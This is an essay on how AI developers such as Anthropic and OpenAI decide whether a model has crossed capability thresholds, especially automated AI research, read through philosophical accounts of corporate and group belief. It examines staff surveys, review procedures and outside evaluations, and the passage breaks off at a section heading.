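# What it means for an AI company to believe its model has crossed a threshold

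## What is a capability threshold, and who decides that a model has crossed it?

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which are written policies listing dangerous things a future model might be able to do. Each item on the list is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company says it will add safeguards, restrict use or report. One common threshold is the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. Another, which has caused the most argument, is the ability to do the work of the company's own AI researchers.

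The company itself usually judges whether its model has reached a threshold, so a lot depends on what the company believes. That belief can be hard to identify, because a company has staff who disagree, committees, executives who give interviews, and documents that don't always match. Philosophers and courts have long argued over what it takes for an organization to believe anything.

In November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave what look like opposite answers on consecutive days. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced its newest model on 9 November. The model came with a system card, a developer's report on how it tested a new release. In it, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider Mythos 5.2 to have met its threshold for automated AI research, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it amended the filing for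 its planned public share sale and told investors that it had met that threshold. Anthropic based the determination in the filing on "what we expect from future models" and on the company's overall pace, not on anything it had observed in current models. Zinner (2026) quotes both documents in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.

To tell whether Anthropic changed its mind overnight or held both views at once, we need to know what the threshold is and who decides whether a model has crossed it.

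### Two thresholds for AI that improves AI

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research, including research on itself). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for each. A model at the High level significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical level creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent.

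A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers had in 2024. OpenAI must then have stronger security controls. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it meets either of two indicators. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, and sustains this pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies about twenty weeks in 2024. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

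The post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises the lagging indicator on three grounds: the alarm sounds too late, OpenAI certifies itself, and nobody could measure the indicator. The post estimates that about three years' worth of progress would accumulate before the alarm. This is correct if "several months" means about seven, since seven months at five times the 2024 speed bring thirty-five months of 2024-speed progress. The post also points out that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the system card for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with no external evaluator. The complaint about lateness applies less to the leading indicator, which has no waiting period. The complaint about measurement still applies, because OpenAI's framework gives no test for recognising a superhuman research scientist, just as it doesn't define a generation.

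Anthropic's counterpart is its automated-research threshold. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July 2026, describes the concern broadly as AI that could replace or dramatically speed up large teams of top researchers in fields such as energy, weapons or AI itself. For now, the company tests for this ability only in AI research. It will consider the threshold met if it determines that either of two conditions holds.

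The first route requires Anthropic's models to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.

The second route is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, and it has several conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities, taken together, improve.
2. The new rate must be double two different baselines. One is the rate the company would expect if AI were making no significant contribution to AI research. The other is the fastest rate it has actually seen without such a contribution, sustained over at least three generations of models.
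3. It must be plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
4. If the trend continued, even greater acceleration would have to seem likely.

"Double" here means that one year brings as much progress as two years would have at the baseline rate. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, the effective scale-up is 3 × 3 = 9. These gains multiply from year to year, so two normal years bring a scale-up of 9 × 9 = 81. A doubled rate therefore requires an 81-fold scale-up in one year, and an 18-fold one falls far short. Making researchers twice as productive isn't enough either, since twice the input need not bring twice the progress.

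The threshold's wording has changed a good deal. Version 3.0, from February 2026, referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) conceded in April that this could be read as doubled progress or doubled productivity, and said it meant progress. In July it decided that steady or slowing overall progress would not count as crossing, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools, because such a trend gives no strong reason to expect a runaway. The company admits in the July changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A finding of "not crossed" from March 2026 is therefore based on a slightly different definition from one made in August 2026.

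Anthropic's threshold is much easier to reach than OpenAI's. It requires a factor of two, whereas OpenAI's lagging indicator requires five, an expectation is enough to meet it, and the role of AI need only be plausible. But the consequences of reaching it are lighter. Anthropic commits to ambitious security research, to logging and analysing all critical AI development work (it calls this "eyes on everything"), to systematic alignment assessments, to better testing of its own safeguards, and to Risk Reports on all of this with outside review. It does not commit to stopping, except in two cases. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such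 a model, or will soon have one, can make that kind of argument, it must delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. A company would probably find it easier to admit crossing a threshold that requires reports and security projects than one that requires it to shut down its research.

### From test results to a verdict

A determination is a formal decision that a model, or a trend, has or has not crossed a threshold. A test alone can't settle this, so people gather evidence, make a recommendation and then decide, and others learn the outcome afterward.

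Anthropic makes these decisions mainly through its Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. In-house experts carry out the assessments and write a draft, which colleagues and usually some trusted outsiders then criticise. The draft and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose job is to implement the policy. They make what Anthropic calls "the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or release. The Responsible Scaling Officer also makes the judgement calls on what the policy means.

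The two officers then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. They need explicit approval from the board and the trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. The trust can also demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. Its largest power lies outside the safety policy. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust can generally elect and remove the directors who will together make up a majority of the board. It could therefore eventually replace the people who oversee the chief executive, though that would be a slow way to overturn a decision. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, is one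 of the two officers who decide and also sits on the board that they inform.

Next, at least 200 employees receive the full report, and everyone with regular clearance receives a version with minimal redactions. The public gets a more heavily edited version. Employees who think the company has broken its policy can report this anonymously.

Outsiders can also take part in the first step. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5.2 before its release under an unpaid agreement, with access to the model, some written answers from Anthropic and an interview with a researcher. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain. METR's summary is useful evidence from outside the company, though Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it before publication. METR wrote the first draft and approved the final text for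 the system card.

The policy sets out this procedure for Risk Reports but has no comparable procedure for threshold determinations made between reports, beyond the Responsible Scaling Officer's general authority to interpret and apply the policy. This gap matters for the determination of 10 November, which came out in a securities filing. Zinner found no separate announcement of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

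OpenAI's process starts with automated tests. For each test, the company sets in advance an "indicative threshold", a score at which a model may have reached the capability level. Staff compile the scores, with any reasons to doubt them, into a Capabilities Report, which goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", meaning evidence that takes more time and resources to gather, such as expert attacks on the model or laboratory studies. OpenAI describes the determination as a "holistic judgment" on all the available evidence, so a score above the indicative threshold is not enough on its own to establish that the model has crossed.

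The group then makes a recommendation, and "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive picks, decides. Leadership also appoints the group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who has the final say within the group. Leadership can act without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". The board of directors oversees leadership. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and call for reports, and the board may reverse a decision where necessary. This is a stronger formal check than Anthropic's, because Anthropic's policy gives its board no explicit power to reverse an ordinary approval. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and OpenAI informs the public about major releases.

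Suppose OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group finds that a model is at the Critical level and the chief executive disagrees. The chief executive makes "all final decisions", so there is little doubt about who decides what OpenAI does. It is much less clear whether the chief executive's view also replaces the group's finding about what the model can do. Under the framework, the group assesses capability levels and leadership makes decisions, but there is no rule for when a decision conflicts with the assessment.

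In August 2026 a dispute broke out about the beginning of this chain. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, the staff who worked out whether its models posed catastrophic risks and how to contain them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the report on 17 August. OpenAI denied it the next day: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." A spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Neither side disputes that senior staff inside existing teams are now responsible for subjects such as biology and cyber, but they disagree about whether that arrangement is still a team.

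Constantin argued that no single team now had an overview of the different dangers. If so, the Safety Advisory Group would be the first to consider the evidence on them together, and it depends on what others send it. OpenAI was still evaluating its models, however. On 7 August, after the reported break-up but before the news of it, the company published a serious finding about one of its unreleased models.

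Google DeepMind relies more on committees. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which has since been revised, calls the company's thresholds Critical Capability Levels and sets alert thresholds for its tests to give warning before a model reaches one. When a model sets off an alert, the company draws up a response plan for corporate bodies to review and approve, such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. Because these are only examples, an outsider cannot tell from the text which council would have the final say, whereas at Anthropic and OpenAI it is possible to identify a responsible office.

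Test results only loosely constrain the decision, according to the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He calls Anthropic's assessments "a function of vibes" because the company gathers a lot of data, finds that the new model does somewhat better than the last one, and then has people decide whether that is enough. He thinks the decisions are usually good, but he wants to know what biology result would have triggered the next threshold, and he disagrees with the decision not to declare that Mythos 5.2 had crossed the automated-research threshold. Anthropic partly agrees with him about the method. When it determined in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the automated-research threshold, it said that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

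### Five verdicts, not two

On paper a model has either crossed a threshold or it hasn't. In practice companies say at least five different things.

Companies do sometimes give a plain answer. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6-Sol had crossed its High threshold in cybersecurity. Anthropic wrote in the Claude Opus 5 system card that the model "does not cross" the automated-research threshold and was not close to substituting for Anthropic's researchers.

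The finding of 7 August was different. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in Astra, then an upcoming model. It based this on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. A model at the Critical level could, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. "Not ruled out" describes the evidence and does not commit OpenAI to believing that Astra had the ability, or even that it probably did. That outcome is also not among the three that OpenAI's framework lists for its Safety Advisory Group. In response, OpenAI tightened its security controls, paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet them, and monitored every use of the model as an agent. It did not announce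 the general halt to development that the framework calls for when a model is actually found to be Critical and no Critical safeguards exist.

A company can also make a precautionary classification, which means applying the rules for a crossed threshold without concluding that the model has crossed it. Anthropic wrote of Claude Mythos 5 that "we treat the model as having" the abilities in its lower biological and chemical category, which covers known weapons. That wording describes a decision about how to act. In the same sentence, Anthropic stated a conclusion about the model itself when it used the words "judge that it does not cross" for the higher category, which covers novel weapons.

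A company can also conclude that a crossing is to be expected. Anthropic wrote this into its automated-research threshold with the word "expect", and the November determination used it. OpenAI's framework similarly requires extra safeguards during development for models that the company forecasts will reach the Critical level, as well as for those already there. But OpenAI treats a forecast as a reason to prepare for a crossing, while under Anthropic's second route an expectation can be enough for the model to count as having crossed.

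Some results do not support any conclusion about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In a test of its ability to run influence campaigns, one version of Claude Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as "inconclusive" because the test seemed too easy to tell strong models apart and used simulated people as its targets.

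Several of these verdicts can be honest at the same time. Suppose the people in charge think there is a one in five chance that a model has crossed the threshold. They can truthfully report that they don't think it has crossed, that they can't rule it out, and that they will treat it as if it had. If a reader sees only one of these statements, their idea of what the company thinks will depend heavily on which one it is.

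### Belief, grounds and truth

When a company announces that its model has not crossed a threshold, we can ask separately whether the company believes this, whether it has good grounds for believing it, and whether it is true.

Critics often confuse whether a company's verdict is correct, whether the company believes it, and whether the evidence supports it. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written after METR saw a private version of that report, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold. If METR is right, Anthropic may have been wrong about where it stood, but that would not show that Anthropic secretly thought otherwise. Nor does a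 company's sincerity show that its verdict is well supported. It may sincerely rely on a test that is no longer informative, and the verdict may still be correct by luck.

Unlike most facts about a model, whether Anthropic has met the threshold by its second route can depend partly on what the company expects. One way to satisfy the route's first condition is for Anthropic to expect a doubling. If it really expects one and the other conditions hold, it has met the threshold even if the doubling never comes. It has not met the threshold by this route if it neither sees nor expects a doubling, even if that is because it has badly misread its own data.

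Anthropic promises that each Risk Report will discuss "whether we believe we've crossed relevant thresholds". That "we" could mean the experts who write the draft, the two officers who approve it, or the whole staff. The simplest proposal is to count how many of the people in question believe a threshold has been crossed.

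## Does a company believe what most of its staff believe?

On a summative account, a group believes a claim when all or most of its members, or of its relevant members, believe it. The philosopher Anthony Quinton gave this view its best-known defence in the 1970s. He argued that groups have no mental life apart from their members, so calling a group angry or convinced is only "an indirect way of ascribing such predicates to its members". Shokri quotes this passage in *Group Belief* and then criticises it.

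One attraction of the account is that it doesn't require a group mind. It also explains why a company's beliefs tend to follow the evidence. People can't usually believe things at will, so if the company's belief consists of theirs, it will change when enough of them watch a model do something they thought it couldn't do. The account also makes it easy to explain how a company can lie, a point stressed by Jennifer Lackey, who defends a modified version of it. If a company announces that its model has not crossed a threshold while nearly everyone who worked on the model believes it has, the company is lying because the announcement contradicts what its staff believe.

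### Who counts, and how many

It is hard to say how many members "most" requires. Britain voted by 52% to 48% to leave the European Union, and people could reasonably disagree about whether the British therefore believed in leaving. Broncano-Berrocal's *Pluralistic summativism about group belief* uses this example to motivate a deliberately vague formula, on which a group believes what "a significant percentage" of its members believe. The vagueness is more awkward for a capability threshold than for a newspaper headline, because safeguards and reports depend on whether the company believes its model has crossed the threshold.

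It is also unclear whose beliefs to count. Most people at a large AI company have probably never considered whether its latest model could replace a researcher. If we count everyone, including recruiters and lawyers, the company may have no belief on the subject. The usual solution is to count only the operative members, whose attitudes or decisions determine, by rule or in practice, what the group thinks.

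Even operative members may not count equally. Broncano-Berrocal imagines a group of ten whose rules give an expert's opinion five points and anyone else's one point. If two experts believe a claim and eight non-experts believe the opposite, the experts win by ten points to eight, and the group believes a claim that most of its operative members reject. This is possible under what he calls weighted summativism, the view that a group believes a claim if enough members whose opinions have sufficient weight believe it.

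The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer may have been the only operative members for Anthropic's verdict on Claude Opus 4.6. "Most" would then mean both of them. If they disagreed, the company would have no belief, unless one officer's opinion had more weight.

Shokri, developing an objection by the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, concludes that for a majority's belief to count as the group's, the members of that majority must be mutually aware that they agree. In Shokri's example, ten friends are planning a camping trip. Each privately thinks that Banff is the best place to go, but none knows that the others think so. If asked where the group wants to go, any of them would say that it hasn't decided yet.

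Broncano-Berrocal describes a case that supports the opposite conclusion. Every member of a board finds the chief executive obnoxious, but promotion depends on getting along with him. They all act as if he were nice, and each thinks the others like him. A shareholder surveys them privately and concludes that the board thinks the chief executive is obnoxious. That seems natural to say, even though no member knew the others agreed.

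An AI company could easily end up like that board. Suppose most of its researchers privately thought a model had crossed a threshold, but each kept quiet because they believed nobody else did. Their silence would make the company unlikely to act on the threshold, so someone trying to predict its behaviour might say it did not believe the model had crossed. Someone who wanted to know what the best-informed people had concluded from the evidence would care much more about the researchers' private opinions.

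Gilbert also objects that two groups with the same members can have different beliefs. In her example, the members of a Food Committee all think that the faculty drinks too much coffee. The same people make up the Library Committee, which has no view on coffee because it deals only with libraries. Similarly, even if most of Anthropic's researchers believed that an OpenAI model had crossed one of OpenAI's thresholds, it would sound odd to say that Anthropic had made up its mind about it. Lackey and other summativists reply that a group's remit doesn't limit what it can believe. Their reply seems right for a casual use of "believe", but a determination is a company's answer to a question it has set itself.

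Shokri tries to deal with such cases by changing what the members must believe. On his account, a group believes a claim if a sufficient majority of its members believe the claim *given the group's own considerations*, and are mutually aware of this. Those considerations include the group's rules, discussions and internal hierarchy. A researcher might personally think that Opus 4.6 was as useful as a junior colleague, and also believe that, given Anthropic's written definition, it had not crossed the threshold. Only the second belief would count towards Anthropic's belief. Shokri calls his account non-summative because the members need not believe exactly what the group believes, but it still requires a majority of members to hold the relevant belief.

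Broncano-Berrocal doubts that any one of these versions fits every case. He defends pluralistic summativism, the view that there is more than one kind of group belief, each with its own conditions, but that a group can never believe something none of its members believes. Earlier pluralists sorted beliefs by the type of group. Christian List, for instance, separated the corporate beliefs of organized bodies from the aggregate beliefs of a population, which resemble the result of an opinion poll. Broncano-Berrocal wants an account that doesn't depend on sorting groups by type, because philosophers still disagree about how to do that.

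He also argues that philosophers in this debate rely too much on their reactions to invented cases, when a small change to a case can reverse the reaction. He would weigh those reactions together with theoretical considerations, such as whether an account distinguishes a group's lies from its sincere statements.

If he is right, a company with a clear chain of command can also have the sort of belief that a poll of its staff would find. "Anthropic believes that Opus 4.6 has not crossed the threshold" could then be true of its staff and false of its two officers, or the other way round. We would have to ask which group the speaker meant before arguing about whether the sentence is true.

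### Sixteen members of staff

In February 2026 Anthropic came close to actually counting how many of its staff believed a model had crossed a threshold. Under the version of its automated-research threshold in force at the time, it had to decide whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher.

Anthropic had built automated tests to rule this out, reasoning that a model that failed them could not be near the threshold. Opus 4.6 passed most of them. In one, it made the code for training a small language model run 34 times faster. The pass mark was a fourfold speedup, which Anthropic took to represent four to eight hours of human work. The tests no longer provided useful evidence, so Anthropic based its determination "primarily on an internal survey of Anthropic staff".

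The company surveyed sixteen members of its technical staff on whether Opus 4.6 was more than 50% likely to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that surrounds a model and lets it carry out long tasks). The lowest answer they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

Eleven people chose it. Three thought that replacement was likely with the improvements, and two thought that it was already possible.

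Anthropic then contacted all five who had not answered "unlikely". Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with a yes, for example that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, each of the five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The system card reported that "0 of 16 participants" believed the model could become such a replacement within three months.

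This count was off by one. METR saw the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations, and found in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR thought the accurate summary was that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer. In its original review, METR said that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.

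METR expected Anthropic to correct this in its February risk report and to add the word "modest" to its description of the scaffolding improvements. The survey had asked only about modest improvements, so leaving the word out slightly overstated the result. METR wrote a second version of its review assuming Anthropic would make both changes.

The error hardly matters for a simple summative account, because most of those asked answered "unlikely" both before the follow-ups (11 of 16, or 69%) and after them (15 of 16, or 94%).

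The small sample matters more if the question is what most of Anthropic's technical staff thought. Even if the sixteen had been a random sample, 11 of 16 answering "unlikely" would be compatible with about 44% to 86% of the staff giving that answer (95% confidence interval), so possibly a minority. With 15 of 16, the range is about 72% to 99%. The claim that most of the technical staff thought replacement unlikely therefore depends partly on the follow-up conversations.

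It made sense to have those conversations, because people with different thresholds in mind are not disagreeing about the same claim, and on Shokri's account the belief that counts is the one that uses the group's definition. But Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk, so the conversations could lower the number of yes answers but not raise it. Some of the eleven who said "unlikely" might have been imagining a harder threshold than the written one, and a conversation could have moved them towards yes.

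Critics also worried about pressure on employees. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, wondered whether the follow-ups amounted to reminding people how important it was not to answer yes. The AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in comments Mowshowitz reprinted, saw a "clear potential for groupthink and professional/social pressure", though he did not expect Opus 4.6 to be dangerous. METR thought employees might feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey, but it had no reason to think the pressure had been strong in this case.

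The wording of the survey may have influenced the answers before anyone followed up. Its title referred to "ASL 4", Anthropic's name at the time for its next level of safeguards, and staff read in its opening that their answers would be a main input into the decision to rule that level in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this could lead people to understate what the model could do.

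Better wording of this kind also wouldn't fix the mismatch between the question and the threshold. Anthropic asked people about an entry-level researcher in their own domain, while the threshold concerned such work across the company. An infrastructure engineer who says yes and a language-model researcher who says no can both be right. All five of the original yes answers could have been correct even if the model hadn't crossed the threshold. Anthropic seems to have understood this, since it expected a model over the threshold to receive many yes answers "across most or all internal domains". But a summative account adds up beliefs in the same claim, and these sixteen people were judging several different claims.

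### Sixteen people at 40%

Suppose all sixteen had thought there was a 40% chance that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Each would have ticked "unlikely". Anthropic could then have truthfully reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold, even though their average credence (the probability they assigned to the claim) would have been 0.4.

If they had all put the chance at 1%, the published result would have been the same. The survey could not distinguish between these two groups, although one thinks the danger sign is forty times as likely as the other does.

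This is a serious problem because Anthropic used the survey to support a risk rating. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, rated the risk from automated research "very low" on the grounds that Opus 4.6 was "far from" being able to automate all the work that research in key fields requires. An average credence of 0.4 that the model could soon replace a junior researcher would be poor support for that rating. METR made the same complaint about the range from 0% to 50%, and recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or letting people write in any percentage.

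Anthropic could fairly reply that the survey used a lower bar than the risk report. Replacing one junior researcher is much easier than automating a whole field, so someone might put the first at 40% and the second at 1%. The low number would then come from an estimate of the gap between the two abilities, which the survey didn't cover.

The sixteen people's evidence overlapped too much for their individual doubts to add up to a confident group judgment. They worked at the same company with the same model, and they had probably heard about many of the same successes and failures. If each had started at even odds and reached 40% through evidence that none of the others had, combining all that evidence would have brought the probability down to about 0.15%.

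The coarse options also blur the difference between not believing that a model has crossed the threshold and believing that it hasn't. Someone who puts the probability at 45% doesn't believe the model has crossed, but would be unlikely to say they believe it hasn't. On a summative account, sixteen such people would show only that the company doesn't believe its model has crossed, not that the company believes the model is below the threshold.

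Mowshowitz thinks 50% was the wrong bar. He says someone who puts the chance of crossing at 10% should already treat the model as over the threshold, because the company's task was to rule the danger out. He also doubts that the first model to cross would get many answers above 50%. I find this convincing as a criticism of the safety decision, because early cases are usually unclear. But it doesn't show that the staff believed the model had crossed, and Mowshowitz himself accepts that Opus 4.6 was probably close to the threshold but not there yet.

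Another difficulty is that the staff's estimates of how much Opus 4.6 increased their own output varied widely, from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%. If all sixteen gave a figure, removing one answer of 700% would lower the mean to about 115%.

It would be strange to say that Anthropic believed in a 152% increase, since perhaps nobody on the staff thought the increase was that size. A head count works for yes-or-no questions, but when the question is about a quantity, most of the staff may agree only on something vague, such as that the model helps a lot.

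METR doubted that such answers were reliable at all. Its experience running randomized trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had made it sceptical that people's impressions of what AI does for their work are well calibrated. It rated this issue and the coarse options as significant, and the small sample, the framing and the selective follow-ups as minor.

METR also had significant objections to the wider argument. It said models might speed up AI progress dramatically without automating all of it, for instance by running every experiment while humans chose the direction. It added that Anthropic had given no explicit argument for treating AI research as an early warning for other dangerous fields.

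METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would "likely disagree" with the conclusion if it had only the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

### From the count to the officer

Anthropic changed which staff it surveyed for Opus 4.6. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of its models, but this one deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance. Anthropic reasoned that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, which would distort the results, but that people who rarely use a model can't have an informed opinion of it. This is the philosophers' question about whose opinions should have weight. Anthropic said it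 eventually wanted to survey a wider range of staff and take both concerns into account.

The survey appeared again in April 2026, in the system card for a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Of the eighteen people Anthropic asked, one thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave the model a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall after a "clarifying dialogue", as they had the last time, but it published the original answers without holding one. This was an improvement, because readers could see the disagreement and judge the company's explanation.

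The stronger model received at most five yes answers out of eighteen, while Opus 4.6 had received five out of sixteen before the follow-ups. This is a little puzzling, because staff now estimated, on average, that they were about four times as productive as they would be without AI, compared with a median of twice as productive for Opus 4.6. The samples were small and the methods differed, so the mismatch may be noise. Staff may also have shifted their idea of what a junior researcher does towards whatever the models still couldn't do.

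By then Anthropic had replaced the entry-level threshold with an early form of its current one and was relying less on the survey. It decided that Mythos Preview had not crossed the new threshold mainly because staff had used the model extensively and it did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. The company described this as a qualitative judgement by its Responsible Scaling Officer, based on conversations with employees and on observing how research was going. It admitted that the basis for the judgement was hard to make clear to outsiders.

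So Anthropic went from basing its verdict mainly on a count of survey answers to basing it mainly on one officer's reading of the staff. The survey had always been advisory, though. Anthropic said in February that the survey's main purpose was to inform the Responsible Scaling Officer, and it didn't set in advance how many yes answers would count as crossing the threshold. If ten of the sixteen had said yes, the two officers could still have decided that the model was below the threshold, and the company would have published their decision.

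I therefore think such a survey is evidence of what a company believes but does not establish it by itself. In the version of the summative account that best fits Anthropic's procedure, the beliefs that count are those of the two officers. The staff's answers are good reason to expect that the officers thought Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but they are little evidence of whether the officers put the chance that it had at 1% or 40%.

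## Can a company believe something that few of its members believe?

Suppose Anthropic's two officers had privately doubted the verdict on Opus 4.6 when they approved it, though nothing suggests they did. On a summative account, Anthropic would not have believed its own verdict, even though it published and acted on it. Many philosophers find this hard to accept, because they think groups often hold views that few of their members hold, and sometimes that none of them hold.

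Their main argument, the divergence argument, relies on cases where a group seems to believe one thing and its members another. In *When do groups know*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, Lackey, who rejects the argument, illustrates it with a murder trial. The jurors know of reliable hearsay that the defendant fled the scene with blood on his clothes, but the judge has told them to ignore it. They can't forget it, so each believes he is guilty. The jury may use only the admissible evidence, and on that evidence it believes he is innocent. Lackey's article is about when a group's belief is justified, but the example works equally well for belief itself.

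The jury example is slightly oversimplified, though. A real jury that acquits finds only that the prosecution has not proved its case, and every juror could believe that too.

Compromises make a better example. *Group belief reconceived* (De Ridder, 2022) describes a hiring committee whose members each have a different favourite but all rank Alice second. They agree as a committee that Alice is the best candidate, though none of them believes it. A safety committee could easily do the same. If half its members thought a model was far over a threshold and the other half thought it was nowhere near, they might settle on "close, but not crossed".

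A group may be able to form a belief without meeting. Ball, in *Critical Notice*, imagines an organization with a written policy for a rare situation. The policy's author has left, and none of the current staff has read it or has a view on the matter. If the situation arose, they would look up the policy and follow it. Ball suggests that the organization already has a belief about what to do, because the policy is ready to cause action as a belief does. Safety frameworks contain many rules for situations that haven't happened yet, and most employees probably couldn't recite them.

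### Agreeing to believe

Gilbert's *Modelling collective belief* (1987) proposed the joint acceptance account to explain such cases. On this account, a group believes a claim when its members jointly commit to letting it stand as the group's view, whether or not they believe it themselves.

Gilbert (2015), in *Joint Commitment*, explains this kind of commitment by starting with one person's decision. Sophia decides to have lunch at Cafe Rosso, absent-mindedly walks the other way, and then criticises herself for it. She has made a mistake even if she chose the café on a whim, because she had not changed her mind. But the decision is hers alone, so she can drop it whenever she likes.

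Two people can also make a joint commitment. For example, Bob asks Lily to dance and she says yes. Each has openly expressed readiness to commit, and this is common knowledge between them, meaning that both know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on. Gilbert thinks this is enough to create the commitment. Unless they have a special understanding, neither can cancel it alone.

People who jointly commit to believing something commit to imitating, as far as they can, a single person who believes it. They have to speak and act as that person would, but they don't have to believe it themselves. *Joint Commitment and Collective Belief* (Townsend 2015) discusses Gilbert's example of Roz, who thinks that no country may ever take up arms against another. Mark forcefully maintains that a defensive war is justifiable, and Roz says "Yes, indeed" to avoid an argument. According to Gilbert,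 either of them can now truthfully say "We believe that a defensive war is justifiable", even if Mark doesn't believe it either.

Roz may still disagree out loud, but she has to say first that she is speaking personally. If she just contradicts the shared view, Mark has the right to rebuke her, because they made the commitment together and each owes it to the other to keep it. Gilbert adds that someone can have the standing to demand an action without being justified in demanding it. If a committee member publicly contradicted the committee's verdict on a dangerous model, the other members would have the standing to complain, but they might still be wrong to do so.

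These obligations can also make a group slow to learn. Andersen (2017) notes that on Gilbert's account, collective beliefs can slow scientific change because members can't withdraw alone and risk rebuke or even ostracism if they express contrary beliefs. New evidence about an AI model can arrive within days of a verdict. Even if every committee member privately changed their mind, the company would still believe the verdict until they agreed to drop it.

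No company asks its whole staff to agree on a threshold, so the account needs some way for a few people to commit the rest. Gilbert allows for this. If Jane tells her husband Tom "You decide where we go" and he agrees, his choice commits them both. The philosopher Raimo Tuomela made delegation part of the definition, which Shokri quotes in full. On Tuomela's version, a group believes a claim if:

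1. its operative members, acting in their positions and under the group's system of authority, jointly accept the claim, and therefore ought to go on accepting it;
2. the operative members mutually believe that they have done this;
3. as a result, the other members, once they are properly informed, tend to accept the claim tacitly, or at least ought to;
4. the group as a whole mutually believes that this is so.

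A company can therefore have a belief about a threshold even if one of its engineers has never thought about it. Schwengerer (2022), in *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief*, gives the example of workers at a local Apple store, who are part of Apple but don't decide what Apple believes.

Tuomela saw that his definition allowed some odd group beliefs. He imagined a communist party whose members all accept, in their official roles, that capitalist countries will soon perish, although none personally believes it. He said the party does believe it, but called the belief "spurious". Shokri objects that a spurious belief is a contradiction in terms, because someone who only pretends to believe a claim doesn't believe it.

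### A committee of seven

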